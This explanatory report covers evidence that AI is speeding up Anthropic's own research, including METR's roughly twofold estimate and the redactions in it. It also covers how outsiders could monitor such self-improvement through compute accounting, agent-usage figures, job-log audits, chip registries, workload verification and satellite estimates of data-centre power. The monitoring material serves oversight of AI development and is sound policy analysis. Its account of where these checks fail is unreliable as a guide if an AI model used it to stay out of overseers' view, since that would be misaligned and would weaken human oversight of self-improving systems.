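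The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while the two organisations were in contact, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work.

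The main measurement in METR's 5 November report is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR's overall conclusion draws on more evidence but is less precise. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a judgement, though some accounts present it as a confidence interval. Most of the METR staff on the project came to hold this view, though some disagreement remained. They had reason to expect otherwise,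 because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so a large speed-up would need a remarkable increase in something else.

The AECI result depends on recent models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew them as Models 2, 3 and 4, and that their training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Points far from the break most influence the slope after it, so a few strong recent models can change the ratio considerably.

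Other choices of fit change the estimate further. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart and tried fits that allow a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope still rose to 1.63 times its earlier value, or 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks later to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. These are an amateur's readings of a published chart, but they answer the reasonable objection that the 1.9 might reflect only a jump, because a jump alone does not explain the later models.

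| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, main fit to the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump plus a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

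Every estimate in the table is above 1, but several are well below 2, so some speed-up on benchmark tasks is likely, though a doubling is much less certain. dprkay guesses that the pace was around 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

### Why the public index looks straight

According to Epoch AI's figures for September 2026, the public ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no second bend comparable to Anthropic's. There are at least three possible explanations for the difference.

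The most obvious difficulty is secrecy, because a chart of public models includes only what companies have chosen to release, and the strongest evidence for a bend in the trend comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. He grants that someone looking only at public models could have argued for that explanation.

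The public frontier also follows the best model from any company, while the AECI result follows one company. Suppose that in October 2025 the best model scored 150 and Anthropic's best scored 144, and that both scores had been rising by 15 points a year. If Anthropic then gained 28.5 points in a year and took the lead, the frontier would move from 150 to 172.5. Anthropic's slope ratio would be 1.9 but the frontier's only 1.5, because 6 of Anthropic's 28.5 points would have gone into catching up.

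When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 could overstate how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

The baselines also differ. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, so "on trend" means it has kept that faster pace since. METR's comparison period for its overall judgement starts in March 2024, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for company-specific reasons. In the worked example, if Anthropic's normal rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 28.5 points would give a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

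A flat public trend is therefore weak evidence that no company's progress has sped up. METR did not examine other companies' unreleased models, so Anthropic's internal trend is also weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's role has grown since.

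If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. This nearly reconciles METR's result with Anthropic's statement in September that it saw no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

Each possible cause of the bend should leave other traces, and METR had access to many of them.

| Possible cause | What should also change | What is publicly known |
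|---|---|---|
| Training compute growing faster | Computing power used for successive models | METR is confident this was not the cause |
| More experiments or AI agents | Compute by use; spending on agents | METR saw data on agent spending, but the figures are not public |
| More or better researchers | Staff numbers; who made which improvements | Two researchers whom METR quotes stress hiring |
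| A new training method | A bend that starts with the method and affects some skills more than others | METR suspects non-AI causes in late 2025, but no details are public |
| AI assistance with research | Gains that follow the internal release of better models | METR thinks this now explains most of the speed-up |

Ruling out faster growth in training compute removes the most natural alternative explanation for the speed-up. Compute may still have contributed to capability gains, since it was growing before October 2025 and kept growing afterwards. Steady growth of that kind can sustain a steady trend in capabilities without accelerating it.

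Money rather than AI could still explain the speed-up, as critics argue, because the exclusion covers only training and not companies' other spending on compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points to the economic feedback loop between revenue and compute. Companies can use the extra compute to run experiments or AI agents. dprkay reads OpenAI's published chart as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile of spending doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. That comes to almost $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days, although OpenAI's true cost may be far below the list price.

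If Anthropic's researchers are also using far more AI than a year ago, METR could be right that AI caused most of the speed-up, and the critics could be right that money paid for it. Evidence of a self-improvement loop depends on how much researchers would gain on a fixed budget, because a company can speed up research by buying more hours of AI work only until it can't afford to keep increasing them. dprkay expects only a few more doublings before the cost becomes untenable. A company could separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending by giving comparable research teams the same spending limit, with some using an older model and others a newer one.

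The researchers METR quotes don't all favour AI as the explanation. According to dprkay, one of the 11 called hiring the biggest factor and another called it one of the two biggest. One, identified only as researcher L, favoured an explanation that Anthropic blacked out and replaced with "redacted non-AI factor". Their testimony matters because they know the work, but it does not outweigh company-wide data that METR has seen and readers can't see.

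Timing is another check, because AI assistance has to come before any speed-up it causes. A better model can help with later stages of training fairly quickly, but dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the main and longest phase, take three to six months more to show up. If so, AI assistance in October 2025 could hardly explain a bend in that month. It is a better explanation for the later models, because researchers had used stronger assistants for months before those models finished training.

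Staff reports also suggest that AI is speeding up the work, but they are much less reliable. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's most capable internal model as without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

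Redwood Research's rough formula for converting labour gains into overall progress implies that a real twelvefold labour gain would make progress almost three times as fast if compute stayed the same. A gain of about fourfold would be enough to produce the 1.8-fold speed-up that METR's figures imply. The polls and METR's figures therefore both indicate a speed-up, but the polls, taken literally, imply a much larger one than METR measured.

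### Whether the pace will keep rising

A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a one-off increase in research input would also speed up progress for a while. A self-sustaining loop would make the pace keep rising with each new generation of models. METR reports some evidence that certain growth rates have recently risen further, but the details are not public, and one year of data is too little to establish a second speed-up within the first.

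METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It is not confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. It still concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

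Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Mowshowitz is more alarmed, writing on thezvi that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also mentions a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Todd's projection extends Anthropic's automation index, whose steep rise may not last. METR's finding still makes short timelines more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the result surprised METR's team, it is less likely to reflect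 what they hoped to find.

METR's estimate could also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the future. The AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, on which progress may be faster than on research judgement or long projects. But METR found that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. It is safest to read the 1.9 as describing benchmark performance, since progress on less well-defined work could be faster or slower.

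### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also unsure how to put it together. Even readers of the full report might therefore disagree about what it shows.

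Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the response that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that giving other developers a "roadmap" would increase the risks METR worries about. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own.

The argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method. It is less convincing for some of the figures that would help outsiders most, such as total staff numbers or the share of compute that goes to AI agents, because a competitor would learn much less from them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

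METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second document published on the same day, shows how much a summary can leave out. It compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

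METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems fair, because the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the public wording sounded like a statement that the company was below the threshold.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

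McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. The analysis could include each model's AECI score and training date, with separate fits for a jump and for a bend, without revealing anything about training methods. Outsiders could then test the 1.9 figure and check with each later model whether the line was still getting steeper.

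## Growth in computing power as an indicator

METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up because Anthropic showed it the figures, which everyone else has to estimate. Computing power is still easier to measure than research productivity because it comes from chips that a handful of companies make and sell at high prices.

### From chips sold to operations used

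The most reliable public count is of chips sold. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI takes a chip designer's reported revenue, splits it among products using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each product's share by its price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 680,000 to 930,000. Most of the database's intervals are wider, with the upper bound about twice the lower.

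Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's operations per second by those of an H100. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses rated speeds and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index that includes both grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. Totals in H100e may therefore understate how quickly the number of AI researchers that could be run is growing.

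Chips start working some time after they are delivered. Epoch AI assumes that they come online between 1.5 and 6 months after Nvidia books the sale.

It is harder to find out who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two ways to estimate OpenAI's figure, either by converting the electrical power that OpenAI has disclosed into chips or by dividing its cloud bill by rental prices. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew either 4.5-fold or 3.2-fold in 2025, depending on the method, and a difference that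 large could easily hide an acceleration or be mistaken for one.

Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, although cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain why this share is lower.

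Outsiders can estimate the computation used in a training run if they know enough about either the model or the hardware. If they know the model, they multiply six by its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, the estimate is 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations at 35% of peak speed but only 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 15%. Reinforcement learning usually reaches a lower fraction of peak speed than the main training phase, so the hardware method becomes less reliable as developers do more reinforcement learning.

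Developers of closed models now rarely publish any of these inputs. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute had kept growing at its long-run rate, a frontier model trained a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but there is no public figure for the leading models of 2026 to compare with this estimate.

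Experiment compute is even harder to estimate. The earlier finding that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs covered a single company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

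For the compute that AI agents use to do research, outsiders have no method at all and depend on what companies choose to publish.

### How fast each quantity is growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) is the standard historical source, with data on more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has newer figures for several of the same quantities.

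| Quantity | Growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | 4.1× a year | Since 2010 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× a year | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | Doubles every 9 months (2.5× a year) | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | Doubles every 7 months (3.3× a year) | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
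| Compute of all AI chips sold per quarter | Doubles every 9 months (2.5× a year) | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4× a year | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |

None of these rates is clear evidence of a new acceleration. Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Such product cycles also cause jumps. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, their supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a move to faster models.

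The largest training run cannot keep growing faster than the supply of new chips indefinitely. If the run grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. Part of the growth has also come from longer training, but Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027 and sees little economic sense in extending them further. Growth in training compute may therefore slow for reasons unrelated to whether AI is improving itself.

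### Separating chips from software

Analysts often combine compute and algorithmic efficiency into effective compute, the amount of compute that older algorithms would have needed to produce the same result. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and new algorithms need a third as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. In this example, better algorithms contributed ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, and additional compute contributed 59%.

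That split depends on how quickly AI methods become more efficient, which nobody has measured precisely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that efficiency grew about threefold a year. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute each year's methods needed to predict text equally well. In 2025, Ho and other colleagues estimated about sixfold a year, using capability scores from many benchmarks. Those scores also reflect improvements made after the main training phase, which a test of text prediction largely misses.

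In December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated that once a model has reached a given score, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Later developers can train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and the larger model's compute isn't counted in the smaller one's total. The model that needs the least compute at each date also sets the trend, so a few unusual models can have a large effect. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how soon a capability can be matched with little compute, but not of how much software adds to the most advanced models.

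The capability index (ECI) offers a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues used a calibration in which each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. The table applies this calibration to each efficiency rate, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Efficiency gain a year | Effective compute a year | Share due to software | Implied ECI points a year |
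|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 41% | 18 |
| 6× | 30× | 53% | 22 |
| 16× | 80× | 63% | 29 |
| 60× | 300× | 72% | 37 |

The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. Scher's rates would have moved it at least twice as fast, so they almost certainly don't describe the frontier. A rise of 14 points corresponds to 8.5 times as much effective compute. Software contributed a factor of 1.7 to this if training compute grew fivefold, or 3.4 if training compute grew 2.5-fold. In the second case, software was improving more than twice as fast on a log scale, but outsiders can't tell which case is right without knowing the training compute of the closed 2026 models.

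Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while it answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and longer reasoning have offset falling prices per unit of performance, and sometimes more than offset them. If a developer gets a higher score by letting a model reason ten times as long, a decomposition based only on training compute would attribute the whole gain to better algorithms.

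### What a total can miss

A self-improvement loop can run through software while chip purchases stay on trend. A boom in customer demand can do the reverse. In these invented cases, the figures are yearly growth factors:

| Case | Total compute | Compute for research and training | Algorithmic efficiency | Last two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Software loop | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 22.5 |
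| Boom in demand | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

Someone watching only total compute would raise the alarm in the third case and miss the second.

OpenAI's growth in 2025 looked much like the third case. Its reported cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that research and training made up about $5 billion of the first figure and roughly half of the second. Spending on research and training therefore grew about 1.6-fold, while spending on serving customers grew about 4.5-fold and accounted for two thirds of the increase. The estimates may not use exactly the same definitions, but the difference in growth is too large for that to matter much. Demand still exceeded supply in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so customer demand alone could keep the total rising.

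World totals can also miss growth at a single developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used under 4 million of about 16 million H100e. One of them could double its compute by outbidding other customers, without changing the world total. This stops being possible as the leading developers' share grows. Faster growth at those companies would then require faster growth in chip production, making chip sales a better indicator than they are now.

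### The part that research agents use

A breakdown of each company's computing power by use would reveal much more than the total. In August 2026, for example, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

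The most relevant category is compute for AI agents doing research. OpenAI says that before June, its research staff's agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked, but by mid-August the staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this usage has recently been doubling roughly every month.

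Even this growth would barely show in a company's total spending on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 2,000 researchers and that each used an average of $1,500 of agent time a day, 250 days a year. That would come to $750 million a year at list prices. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so agents would account for 1.5% of it, and doubling their use would add another 1.5%. A large number of agents would also need relatively few chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running a frontier model at once. By that estimate, 1% of the memory could support at least 330,000 agents.

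The usage figures still measure an input, since an agent-workday is a unit of running time and an agent can spend all eight hours on a dead end. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but it says its available compute has grown a lot too, so the record does not show that agents have made each chip more productive. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A self-improvement loop would produce that pattern, since each better model would attract more research work, but so would any popular new tool.

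Measuring only the agents' own compute also leaves out the experiments they start. An agent may write a short script that occupies a thousand chips for a day. A company would need to record, for each job on its cluster, whether a person or an agent started it and whether a person approved it. If agents started a growing share of experiments, and the company got more algorithmic progress from each unit of experiment compute, that would be fairly strong evidence that AI was making research faster. A growing share alone would show only that the company had decided to spend more on agents.

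### Reporting, customer checks and chip registries

Governments have mostly tried to monitor compute through thresholds on training. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to regularly report their compute use.

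Such thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in 2.1 years. The same drop takes about 15 months at a sixfold rate and ten months at Scher's 16-fold rate. The bigger problem for detecting self-improvement is that the thresholds apply to training a model, while most research compute is used for other things. Ten thousand copies of a finished model doing research would involve no new training run, and the improvements in AIDE² did not involve one either.

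Governments could require cloud companies to check their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making them verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train certain large models. It had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Cloud companies are well placed to notice sudden growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. But a developer can divide its work among several providers, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run models on their own companies' chips. Checking a customer's identity also reveals little about what the customer is running. For example, Anthropic's research agents and its paying users may well run the same model on the same kind of server.

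A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Countries that license chip exports already collect some of this information, but a licence doesn't track a chip after it is sold abroad. Epoch AI compared trade records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Even a perfect registry would not show whether a chip served customers or ran experiments.

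### Checking what the chips are doing

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit made the best-known early proposal for verifying workloads. Under his scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were working on. A developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to confirm that the run produced those weights. Inspectors would use supply-chain tracking to work out how many chips they had to sample for a good chance of catching a large undeclared run.

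The proposal suited a time when capability came mostly from a single very large training run. It is less suited to detecting a loop in which agents run thousands of small experiments, because each experiment would be far smaller than the runs the sampling aims to catch. Running a finished model does not change its weights, so snapshots would show that a chip held the model but not whether the model was answering customers or designing its successor. Workload verification of this kind is still a research proposal, and AI developers have no legal duty to adopt it.

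The cluster's own records would be more useful for checking how a company divides its compute among different uses. Every large developer already runs software that assigns chips to jobs. An auditor could compare the job logs with the cloud provider's bill to check that the declared uses add up to the total, then inspect a random sample of jobs to check their labels. If a company declared that agents used 5% of its research compute and the true share was 10%, a sample of 500 jobs, chosen in proportion to the compute they used, would include on average 50 agent jobs instead of 25. The auditor would not need access to the model's weights, but would need to see enough of each job to classify it, and that information is commercially sensitive. This method would also miss any chips that appeared in neither the logs nor the bill.

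## Electricity, water and emissions as indicators

Chips that a company leaves out of its logs and bills still draw electricity and give off heat, so the largest AI data centres are hard to hide. Outsiders can estimate their size without the owner's help, but finding out what the chips are working on is much harder.

### How much electricity data centres use

The most widely used worldwide figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Its *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. For 2025, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh, a rise of 17%. Total electricity demand rose by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

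These totals cover every kind of data centre, including those that handle email, video and banking. AI-focused data centres increased their consumption by 50% in 2025. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes around half of that year's growth in US electricity use to data centres.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centers will use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). The agency previously projected 950 TWh. The new figure comes from its Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

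In both projections, consumption grows slightly more slowly than it did in 2025, by 14% or 16% a year, to rise from 485 TWh to 950 or 1,000 TWh in five years. In the earlier projection, AI-focused data centres triple their consumption by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 50%, they would use 7.6 times as much by then. The IEA expects slower growth because chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce, so consumption above its projections might only mean that supply had caught up.

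Consumption is also lower than capacity. Using 485 TWh in a year means drawing 55 gigawatts (GW) on average. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the IEA's figure for existing capacity as 120 GW, more than twice as much, although that figure is more recent. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often request larger grid connections than they need at first. A company could therefore use much more electricity for a while without building anything new.

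### Observing a site from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find and measure AI data centres. They start from news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and look for three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images are taken often enough to show when builders clear the land and put the roofs on. Counting fans requires sharper commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

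Analysts can make a first estimate of a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW.

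Most checks are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

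Data centers' backup generators usually burn diesel, so their owners need local air-quality permits, and the applications often list each generator's capacity, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a finished building is operating. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

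The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows why several kinds of evidence are useful. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which many sources call xAI. Builders began clearing land there in February 2025. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that the site had reached a gigawatt. By mid-June 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 946 MW of IT power, which covers only the computing hardware.

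According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026 and ran on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, so data from the electricity grid would have missed its power use. Permit files were also incomplete, because the state regulator treats trailer-mounted turbines as exempt from permits for up to a year. Campaigners who sued in April believed there were 33 turbines. The regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, though some may have arrived in between.

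Cleanview estimates that those turbines could generate about 1.3 GW. For operators other than the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI usually assumes that a whole site needs 1.4 times its IT power, which gives 1.32 GW for 946 MW of IT power. The close match is encouraging but may be partly luck. The IEA finds that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load it serves, so the site's power draw can't be determined from turbine capacity alone.

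### From megawatts to operations

Computation can be estimated from power. If each accelerator (AI chip) needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, 946 MW can run about 675,000 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would together perform 2.7 × 10²⁰ a second, or about 7 × 10²⁶ in a 30-day month. That is more than the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations in Grok 4's training run, the largest on public record.

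Both assumptions suit the older H100 chip better than the chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300 processors and at least 220,000 more GB300s. That makes at least 440,000 accelerators at about 2.15 kilowatts each, though Cleanview gives a total of roughly 550,000. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip therefore overstates the number of chips by about 50%. But each newer chip is much faster, with a peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that developers often use for training.

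| Assumptions | Accelerators | Useful operations a second, each | Operations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures for an H100 | 675,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Filing's chips, at 15% of peak speed | 440,000 | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Filing's chips, at 35% of peak speed | 440,000 | 1.75 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The first estimate is close to the second only because its two errors partly cancel. At this site, the largest remaining uncertainty is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach, which changes the answer by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. All three rows assume the whole site runs all month, so each gives an upper limit under its other assumptions.

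Where the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, their type matters at least as much. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised its figures for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, after changing its view of which chips were inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the power estimate fell by 1%, from 199 to 197 MW, while the compute estimate fell by 45%. The same records show how much compute per megawatt varies between sites, counted in H100-equivalents (H100e):

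| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 210 | 293,000 | 1,395 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 269 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle overtook Colossus 2 in October 2026 as the largest site by power, but it has about a quarter less compute. Lake Mariner, which uses Google's TPU v7 chips, has about five times as much compute per megawatt as Wuhu. Ranking sites by energy use without knowing their chip types can therefore give the wrong order for compute.

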